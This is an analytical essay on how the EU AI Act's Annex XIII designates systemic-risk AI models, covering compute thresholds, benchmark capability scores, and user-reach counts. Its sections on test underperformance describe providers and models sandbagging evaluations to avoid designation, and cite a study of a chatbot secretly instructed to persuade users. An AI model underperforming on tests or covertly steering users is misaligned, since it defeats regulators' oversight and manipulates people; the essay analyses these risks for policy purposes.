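Annex XIII only requires the Commission to "take into account" its criteria. Unlike the Basel method, it has no weights, formula or total score above which a model qualifies.

A model that reaches 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate it. By contrast, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

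One model might be trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, match the best models on virology tests and have only 300 business users. Another might be trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, get ordinary test results and have 40,000 business users in the EU. The Commission could designate either, both or neither without contradicting Annex XIII. A Basel supervisor assessing two banks that differed this much would calculate a score for each, and the banks could calculate their own scores in advance.

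One advantage of having no formula is that the Commission can designate a model on the strength of a single criterion, which suits dangers that do not depend on scale or popularity. Basel's supervisors have much less freedom of this kind. In an equally weighted average of seven criteria, evaluations would make up only a seventh of the score, so low figures elsewhere could easily cancel out exceptional results in virology.

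But a provider below the threshold can't tell how close it is to designation, and outsiders can't tell whether the Commission treats similar models alike. Researchers also can't test Annex XIII as Benoit and colleagues tested the Basel method, because it produces no ranking to compare with anything else. The Commission could remedy some of this under Article 52, which empowers it to specify and update the criteria through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. That power probably covers adding thresholds, but it is less clear whether it covers a complete scoring formula.

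A dispute over whether a model can be designated for its reach would be especially hard to predict. Article 51 allows a decision based on "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and two of the seven criteria concern the number of users. Both points support the broader reading in Recital 111, under which a very popular model of middling ability can qualify. The provider could cite the stricter definition in Article 3(65) and argue that there is no obvious way to judge whether an impact is equivalent to a capability. Because the text supports both readings, only a contested designation would settle the question.

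### Three measures of one training run

The first three criteria in Annex XIII largely measure the same thing, so the annex covers less than it appears to. The formula C = 6ND links training compute (C) to parameters (N) and tokens (D), and any two of these figures give the third. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even without information from Meta about its data, dividing the compute by six times the parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

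Now suppose a regulator combined the three into a score. Since these figures range over many orders of magnitude, the natural method would be to add their logarithms:

log N + log D + log C = 2 log C − log 6

The score would rank models in exactly the same order as training compute alone, so the two additional indicators would only make the assessment look broader. In an equally weighted index of all seven criteria, they would also raise the weight of training scale to three sevenths (43%), more than twice the weight of size in the Basel score.

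The overlap is incomplete because the formula leaves out data quality. Unlike training compute, the number of parameters also indicates how cheap a model is to run. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and so does training one with 10 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. But the smaller model needs only a tenth of the computation for each token it generates, so far more people can afford to run it, including people who want to misuse it. Annex XIII leaves open whether the number of parameters is meant to indicate capability, in which case a higher number should count towards designation, or how easily a model can spread, in which case a lower number should.

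### The position in December 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model by decision. Its announcement for 2 August, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), names no designated model. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, reports first enforcement actions and requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, but mentions no designation or qualified alert.

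The slow start has ordinary reasons. The Commission appointed the scientific panel only in June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert before then. In November the panel was still working out the scope of its first tasks. The AI Office also prefers informal talks with providers to formal measures, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

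Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, but no official list seems to exist yet. Many models must already have this status, since the presumption applies without any decision. Outsiders have to rely on estimates, such as Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a correct estimate would not show which duties apply today, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. The European Commission notes that this grace period can also cover a new release derived from an older pre-training run.

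The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the classification rules. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but not the articles between them or Annex XIII. It preserves the Commission's powers to revise the compute threshold and the criteria by delegated act.

The Commission has not used either power yet. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The article does not specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned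 to brief member states that September, and preferred to keep the question out of its wider simplification of digital rules.

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre brought together outside experts to study how to categorise models and judge when they pose systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) lists the six resulting reports, which include one on compute thresholds.

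In February 2026, an internal document listed the criteria for designating systemic-risk models among the items the Commission had "de-prioritized", according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The review of the compute threshold remained a priority, but it was unclear whether the de-prioritised items might still arrive that year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although tens of models were about to cross the existing one. The threshold for the presumption remains 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act, so one adopted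 in December 2026 would be unlikely to take effect before March 2027.

This order of priorities is awkward, because raising the threshold would make the neglected criteria more important. Under the central forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude about 84 models that the present threshold would cover at the end of 2028. The Commission would then have to identify the dangerous ones individually, using criteria that it has not yet turned into a working method.

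## Benchmark scores as a measure of capability

Annex XIII doesn't explain how to turn benchmark results into a decision about a model. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six Joint Research Centre studies, offers a formula, which the Commission has not adopted. The formula combines four benchmark results into one capability score. A model counts as having high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses.

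### Four results, one score

The four benchmarks are public sets of questions with known answers:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has short programming tasks.

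A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this pattern to summarise several results in one number. With two benchmarks, one could plot each model as a point, with one result on each axis. If the results rise together, the points form a long, narrow diagonal cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is the model's score. The same method works with four benchmarks, where the cloud has four dimensions.

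The method has four steps:

1. *Standardise the results.* The regulator keeps a table of many models' results. From each result *x*, it subtracts the benchmark's average *m* and divides by the standard deviation *s*, so that a benchmark with widely spread results doesn't dominate.
2. *Extract the first component.* PCA gives each benchmark a number *v*, its contribution to the direction in which the models differ most.
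3. *Turn the component into weights.* Each benchmark's weight is *v* ÷ *s*. A constant is then subtracted so that an average model scores zero.
4. *Set the cut-off.* The regulator picks a model that it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the cut-off.

With results expressed as fractions between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = Σ (weight × result) − 5.25

The table gives the weights that Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated and applies them to an invented model.

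| Benchmark | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.80 | 2.08 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.60 | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 1.84 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.92 | 1.82 |

The last column adds up to 7.70, so the model scores 7.70 − 5.25 = 2.45. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. GPT-4o scores 0.99, so the invented model is well above the cut-off.

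The weights differ mainly because of the standardisation. In the component itself, each of the four benchmarks contributes between 23% and 26%. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because models' results vary least on it. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with 24 for HumanEval. Benoit, Hurlin and Pérignon proposed the same kind of correction for the Basel score.

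A regulator probably doesn't need PCA. With PCA, nine of the 33 models in the study's table score at least as high as GPT-4o, and a plain average of the four benchmark results selects the same nine. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend equal weights if the regulator wants the simplest reasonable method.

### Observational scaling laws

The case for using a single number comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analysed the results of 77 open models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. (A family is a set of models of different sizes with a similar training recipe, such as Llama 2.) The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The paper interpreted the first as general capability, the second as mathematical and coding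 reasoning, and the third as programming.

Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the same relationship that Ho and colleagues later used. The fit was close (R² above 0.9), but the slope and height of the line differ between families. Training compute therefore predicts capability well only if one already knows how efficiently that family turns compute into capability, which benchmark results don't require. The researchers call these relationships observational scaling laws because they come from existing models, whereas ordinary scaling laws require training a new series of models.

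Ruan and colleagues tested the idea on tasks that earlier researchers had thought models learn suddenly at a certain scale. They fitted their equations to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on the capability components were accurate, while those based on training compute were much worse. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using only simple benchmarks and weaker models. This is good evidence that a few inexpensive tests can indicate broader abilities, at least for models of that generation.

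The same equations can convert a model's capability into the compute, in FLOP, that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. A similar conversion shows how misleading raw compute can be. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but a model built to GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to match GPT-5. This figure uses the average slope that Ho and colleagues estimated. The slope is uncertain, and their separate estimates for the three Llama generations give multiples ranging from 16 to over 100.

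In the Joint Research Centre study, the first component explains 69% of the variation between models and the second another 18%. A single score therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation.

### Robust rankings and a fragile cut-off

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much the ranking changed when they disturbed the data. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of those pairs changed order.

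| Disturbance | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study gives both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical use, but adds in the annex that the method needs a more rigorous analysis.

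A high tau is weak evidence that a benchmark score would correctly classify models near the cut-off, which matter most to a regulator. Most of the 528 pairs match a strong model with a much weaker one, and small errors can't reverse their order. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is only 0.12 above the cut-off set by GPT-4o, and Mistral Large is 0.05 below it. Even the smallest noise tested, 2.5 points on each benchmark, typically moves a model's score by 0.13. That is more noise than a change of prompting style would normally cause, according to the paper, but half as much would still move a score by more than Mistral Large's distance from the cut-off. For models this close, the regulator would need repeated runs, or a margin within which it considers other evidence.

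The table also contains some strange results. DeepSeek-R1 has the third-lowest score, −2.66, because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed as solving 73% of the hardest mathematics problems, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That must be an error, or one of the few missing results that the authors estimated. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept with many known failures, so its value is in showing how the method works.

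### Testing in stages

Testing every model on every benchmark would waste money, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest three stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where they must score at least 40% and 45% respectively. Only those that pass take the remaining tests, which in the full proposal include two sets of longer tasks in software engineering and machine learning. A benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up.

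The first stage removes 19 of the 33 models. The second removes three more if failing either test is enough for exclusion. Of the remaining 11, nine score at least as high as GPT-4o, so the stages exclude no model that the full formula would have selected. However, the authors call the percentages illustrative and may have chosen them with these results in mind. The stages also add a risk of false negatives. With 50% on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1 would have been excluded at the first stage, and nobody would have run the later tests that might have exposed the mistake.

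### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a similar score for many more models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on the statistical model of Ho and colleagues, in which each AI model has a capability *C* and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As its capability rises further, its score approaches 100% along an S-shaped curve. Because the calculation estimates the difficulty of every benchmark, it can compare models tested on different benchmarks, provided that the sets of benchmarks overlap enough, whereas PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark.

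Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The index has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-5 is as large as GPT-5's lead over the original GPT-4, but the newer lead took 15 months to develop and the earlier one took 29.

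An average over many tests also seems to predict other abilities better than most single tests do. Ho and colleagues compared their combined score with the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 75% for GPQA-diamond alone and a median of 62% across 18 benchmarks. A few single benchmarks did better than the combined score, but on far fewer models.

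The next table sets the two capability scores beside training compute. The index values and their 90% intervals come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Joint Research Centre score | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3's, plus reinforcement learning | −2.66 | 140 (137–141) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.83 | 133 (129–136) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.11 | 129 (123–131) |
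| GPT-4o | Not published | 0.99 | 129 (124–131) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.52 | 129 (125–131) |

The compute threshold covers Llama 3.1 405B and excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Under the Joint Research Centre formula, a capability cut-off at GPT-4o's level would exclude Llama and cover the other two. Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama are nearly tied on Epoch AI's index, so a regulator should not give much weight to their order. But both scores put DeepSeek-V3 ahead of Llama, which used more than eleven times as much compute.

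In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could use such probabilities to designate a model once it has, say, an even chance of matching the reference model. The regulator would set the required probability according to how much worse it considers a false negative than a false positive.

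### A cut-off that has to move

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off, the table of models and the testing instructions every six months. By July 2025 they already considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. Updating every six months is not too often, because the frontier rises by about 14 index points a year, so a reference model chosen at one update falls about seven points further behind the frontier by the next.

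Suppose the regulator had set the cut-off at o1's score of 143 points and never changed it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, has 145 points and would therefore be designated, even though the best model at the time had almost 159, about a year's progress ahead. Qwen is also almost certainly far below the compute threshold. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula C = 6ND it would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, over thirty times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

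Under the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, the Qwen model should probably not qualify. Raising the cut-off would exclude both it and o1. But if o1 could help someone cause serious harm when it was new, it still can after better models appear. Whether the danger has shrunk depends on whether defences have improved since, which a capability score doesn't measure.

### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

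A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues define this as the three most capable models scoring within one percentage point of the maximum, and they would let the regulator lower the maximum if some of the official answers are wrong. In 2025 they suspected that HumanEval was saturated and MMLU-Pro nearly so. In their table, o3-mini scores 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5.

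By late 2026, testers had largely stopped using these benchmarks. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro as "legacy evaluations", along with MATH-500, a broader selection from the same collection as MATH-level-5. HumanEval is on neither the current nor the legacy list. A formula built on these four benchmarks would be a poor way to compare the newest models, though the lists don't prove that all four meet the study's definition of saturation.

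A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90. In the study, o3-mini scores 3.11, which leaves 1.79 for all later progress. On Epoch AI's index, o3-mini is 12 points above GPT-4o, and Claude Fable 5.2 is about 33 points above o3-mini. Under the formula, o3-mini scores 2.11 more than GPT-4o, but Claude Fable 5.2 could score at most 1.79 more than o3-mini, even though the second gap is almost three times as large on Epoch AI's index. This saturation does little harm while the cut-off is as low as GPT-4o's score, but it becomes a serious problem once the regulator raises the cut-off towards the frontier, as the Act's definition seems to require.

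Replacing old benchmarks solves this but creates more work. New benchmarks change the weights and the constant, so a score of 0.99 in one edition doesn't mean the same in the next. The regulator would have to retest the reference model each time, and would need access to it even after its provider had withdrawn it from sale. Epoch AI's method works better here because it puts old and new benchmarks on one scale, but it has difficulty with scores at the very top. On its S-shaped curve, a perfect score corresponds to unlimited capability, so the calculation has to treat it as slightly less than perfect. This adjustment is probably the source of the problem that *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes.

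Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. The study's proposal is vulnerable to contamination because it favours public benchmarks, which let providers calculate their own scores. The study suggests adding hidden test sets. Artificial Analysis (2026) has gone further, drawing 60% of its index since October from tests with private questions or withheld answers.

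If the model under assessment is contaminated, its score is too high and it may be designated wrongly, whereas a contaminated reference model makes the cut-off too high, so dangerous models may be missed. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. Comparing open models with a closed reference model could therefore make the open models look more capable than they are.

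Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured how contamination affects a capability score used to track AI prices. Leaving out suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to shift the estimated fall in prices considerably. This result favours the Joint Research Centre's approach, because a cut-off tied to a reference model depends mostly on the ranking. A rule that designated every model within ten points of the leader would be much more vulnerable to contamination, because it depends on the distances.

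### Prompts, tools and deliberate underperformance

A model's results also depend on how testers run it. Many of the best published results on MMLU-Pro come from elaborate methods, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and letting it try eight times. To prevent such differences, Hobbhahn and colleagues specify that the model reasons step by step, sees no examples, and takes MMLU-Pro once and the other three benchmarks three times each. For longer tasks, it gets at least a command line, the programming language Python and a tool for editing files.

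They argue that the tests need only show relative differences, so testers don't have to get the best possible performance out of each model. This is reasonable as long as the procedure suits all models about equally. But DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, scored near the bottom because of a token limit that most models could work within. Someone misusing a model could also choose better tools and allow more inference than the official test does.

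Providers have a reason to score badly, since a low score spares them extra duties. The authors reply that a low score would damage a provider's reputation with customers. They would also forbid providers from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and would rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. If the regulator got a much higher score with the same procedure, that score would replace the provider's.

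The last measure is the most convincing. Concern for reputation does little to deter a provider from deliberately lowering the score of a model just above the cut-off. Qwen2.5-72B could have dropped below GPT-4o by losing less than four percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone, and few customers would notice that loss on a benchmark the industry has stopped using.

A model might also recognise a test and underperform without its developer intending it to. The study doesn't discuss this, and deterrents aimed at providers would not prevent it. Famous public benchmarks are probably the easiest to recognise, since training data is likely to contain descriptions of them. Hidden test sets would help somewhat. If a model did much worse on well-known questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the regulator would have reason to be suspicious. The comparison would not detect a model that recognised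 both sets as tests and did equally badly on each.

### General capability and specific dangers

Even an accurate measure of general capability can be a poor guide to a particular ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported an overall index of 166 for Astra, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower overall index, 164, but a higher one for software engineering, 167. If the concern were hacking, ranking the two models by their overall index could put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cybersecurity, using many tests that the general index leaves out.

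The mismatch is greater for specialised models. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, has an index of 96, the same as the smallest of Meta's original general-purpose LLaMA models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. The Joint Research Centre formula would not work for ESM3, which isn't built to answer general-knowledge questions in English.

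High scores can also mislead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Benchmarks favour problems with clear, checkable answers, but employees and attackers also have to deal with unclear goals and incomplete information.

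Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, object more generally that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks that EU rules address. Hobbhahn and colleagues largely accept this limit. Their score concerns only high-impact capabilities, and they note that coding tests would not be effective in an assessment of biological abilities. The Joint Research Centre's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study, proposes adding a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which would help identify a capable model whose danger a general score misses. But if a model had to set off both triggers, a specialised biology model would still avoid designation because it would fail the general test.

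## Number of users as a measure of potential harm

A capability score describes what a model can do for one person and doesn't reflect how many people use it. Annex XIII of the AI Act includes two criteria for this, the number of business users and the number of end-users, but gives no method for counting either. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose one in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the six Joint Research Centre studies. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for instance by typing a question into a chatbot. People who only read an article that a model wrote don't count. If they did, nearly everyone on the internet would be within reach of every major model, and the number wouldn't help tell models apart.

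### Who counts and who reports

People use a model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. Röttger and colleagues want whoever hosts the model, whether the developer or another company, to report up to three figures for it every month.

| Type of access | What the host counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
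| App or website with registration | Registered users who sent more than N requests | Little, as one account is usually one person |
| App or website without registration | Internet (IP) addresses that sent more than N requests | One person may use several addresses |
| API | Customers who sent more than N requests | One customer may run an app with many users |

The study does not set a value for N. N should be above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

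Small hosts would not have to report. The researchers expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of hosts to report. The regulator could also set the threshold so that reports cover, say, 90% of all use. The regulator would then add up each model's users across all reporting hosts, and reach would count towards designation only if the total was high enough, probably in the millions. The researchers can't be more exact because nobody knows how many hosts there are or how many Europeans use each model. They suggest collecting reports for several months before fixing either threshold.

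A threshold in the millions is far higher than the 10,000 registered business users at which the Act presumes a high impact on the market. The number of business users doesn't measure how many people use a model, because 10,000 freelancers might be the only people using it through their accounts, while the same number of retailers might make it available to half of Europe's population.

The study rejects surveys because they would be expensive and would count users of products, whereas the AI Act designates models. People know that they use ChatGPT, but few know which version of which model answers them. Hosts have this information, but the study does not settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly figures from a host that did not develop the model.

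### Small biases, many users

The harm Röttger and colleagues describe comes mainly from bias, a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. The same slant repeated in millions of conversations could gradually change what a society believes, even though a single slanted answer hardly matters. For example, a model might produce arguments against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, or repeat gender stereotypes when it writes stories. Even a model far from the frontier could cause this harm without anyone misusing it.

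The study argues that a large number of users alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but that its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now". The first claim depends partly on excluding models used in infrastructure, healthcare or finance, where a failure could be severe even with few users. The study infers the second from how widely people already use these models and doesn't measure any actual harm. Some harm is very likely, but whether it is large enough to call systemic depends on how far a chatbot can shift its users' views in ordinary use.

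### An experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The best evidence so far comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.
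- 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. The table gives the shift towards the side the chatbot argued, with 95% intervals in brackets.

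| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect on attitudes is just about distinguishable from zero, while the 1-point change in support is not.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested questions to create more openings. Even then, 40% never saw it. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives the average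 effect, apart from rounding:

average effect = share of users reached × effect on each user reached = 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

People who did receive the arguments in the covert conversations still shifted their views only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. The covert arguments were weaker because they were made in passing, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

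The comparison probably overstates the effect of the open conversation somewhat, because the researchers measured it immediately afterwards and cancelled the follow-up survey that would have shown how much of it lasted. They also deliberately kept the covert instruction mild. A company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to, though a pushier chatbot would be easier to detect. Even with the mild instruction, users were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

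### One point across a large user base

The total shift in opinion is the average effect multiplied by the number of users. If a model has 100 million users, an average effect of one percentage point is a shift of one million people. The interval around that estimate runs from 1.6 million people moving opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 million moving in it, so the number of users is known much more precisely than the average effect.

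A shift of that size could decide a close vote. If 40% of voters use the same model and it moves one in a hundred of them from no to yes, the yes vote rises by 0.4 points and the no vote falls by 0.4, so the gap changes by 0.8 points. Velez and colleagues warn that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. But they chose an issue on which people are easy to move, and they expect a smaller effect on a polarised one. Their chatbot also argued against whatever each person already believed. A company that favoured one outcome would gain no votes from users who already agreed with it, so the shift across all its users would probably be below one point.

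At 21 points per conversation, a chatbot that argued openly with 5% of its users would change about as many minds as one that argued covertly with all of them. Persuasiveness also varies between models. In survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots outperform standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Two models with equal numbers of users could therefore do quite different amounts of harm.

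Röttger and colleagues describe the threat of a slanted answer to a question the user chose to ask, which neither covert nor open persuasion quite matches. A smaller test within the Velez experiment comes closer. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. This effect is several times that of the covert arguments, but again only among people who had the conversation. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

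I think this evidence supports a weaker form of the threat model. Small effects add up across a large user base, and the number of users limits how far a bias can spread. But the number doesn't show whether a model is biased, or how often its users raise subjects where the bias matters. A programming assistant with 50 million users probably has less influence on public opinion than a general chatbot with 10 million.

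### Downloadable models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without telling the developer. The most visible substitute for a user count is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open language models, uses downloads as its primary measure of adoption. Its data on actual use come from one service, OpenRouter, and cover only the ten most used open models each month.

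Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site's servers count requests for certain files and that the user sends no information. One download may come from a student who opens the model once or from a company that goes on to serve a million customers. The public figures are also less exact than the deduplicated ones that *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) obtained for its history of downloads. Finally, download counts don't fall when people stop using a model, but a regulator would need to know when the number of users drops back below the trigger.

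Röttger and colleagues get around this by having each company that hosts a model count its users. If forty companies offer the same open model, each reports its own number and the regulator adds them up. The count excludes people who run a model privately on their own computers, on the grounds that they are too few to matter when the threshold is in the millions of users.

Small hosts create a bigger gap in reporting. If a thousand hosts each serve a model to 4,000 users and the reporting threshold is 5,000, the regulator receives no reports about a model with 4 million users. The researchers expect a few large hosts to serve most users, which would make the gap modest, but nobody can confirm that until reporting begins.

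People who run models privately matter most for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to run an open model at home, where no host can see or block the requests. Even a complete count of users would not measure this danger, which depends on what the model can do and how easily people can obtain it.

### One customer with millions of users

A business that builds a model into its own product is a single customer to the model's provider. In *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), the House Select Committee on China criticised Airbnb and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, for building products on Chinese models. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee later questioned the delivery company DoorDash about the same practice. Under the business-user criterion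 in Annex XIII, a company like Airbnb would count as one user towards the threshold of 10,000, however many travellers used its chatbot.

The host-based method handles this case much better, because the company running the chatbot would have to report the chatbot's users. The API provider would also count the company as one user, but one extra user makes no difference to a total in the millions.

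The number of users understates potential harm when a model affects people who don't use it. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort ten million claims a year. Only the insurer's staff count as users, although a bias in the model could affect every claimant. Counting people affected by automated decisions would fix this, but it would bring back the problem that almost everyone is within reach of every large model.

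### Models without outside users

A model that a developer keeps for internal use has very few users. Röttger and colleagues' method would count employees, but there would be far too few of them to approach a threshold in the millions. The model could still be dangerous, because an outsider might steal it or it might act outside its developer's control.

User counts also give no warning before a release. If a provider switches an app with 100 million users to a new model, the model goes from no outside users to 100 million in a day, and the monthly report arrives weeks later. A regulator could get earlier notice by asking which service will use the model and how many users it already has.

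### The 45 million threshold in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act designates online services by a single threshold, 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), that threshold represents 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. Unlike the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, the user threshold doesn't go out of date as technology improves.

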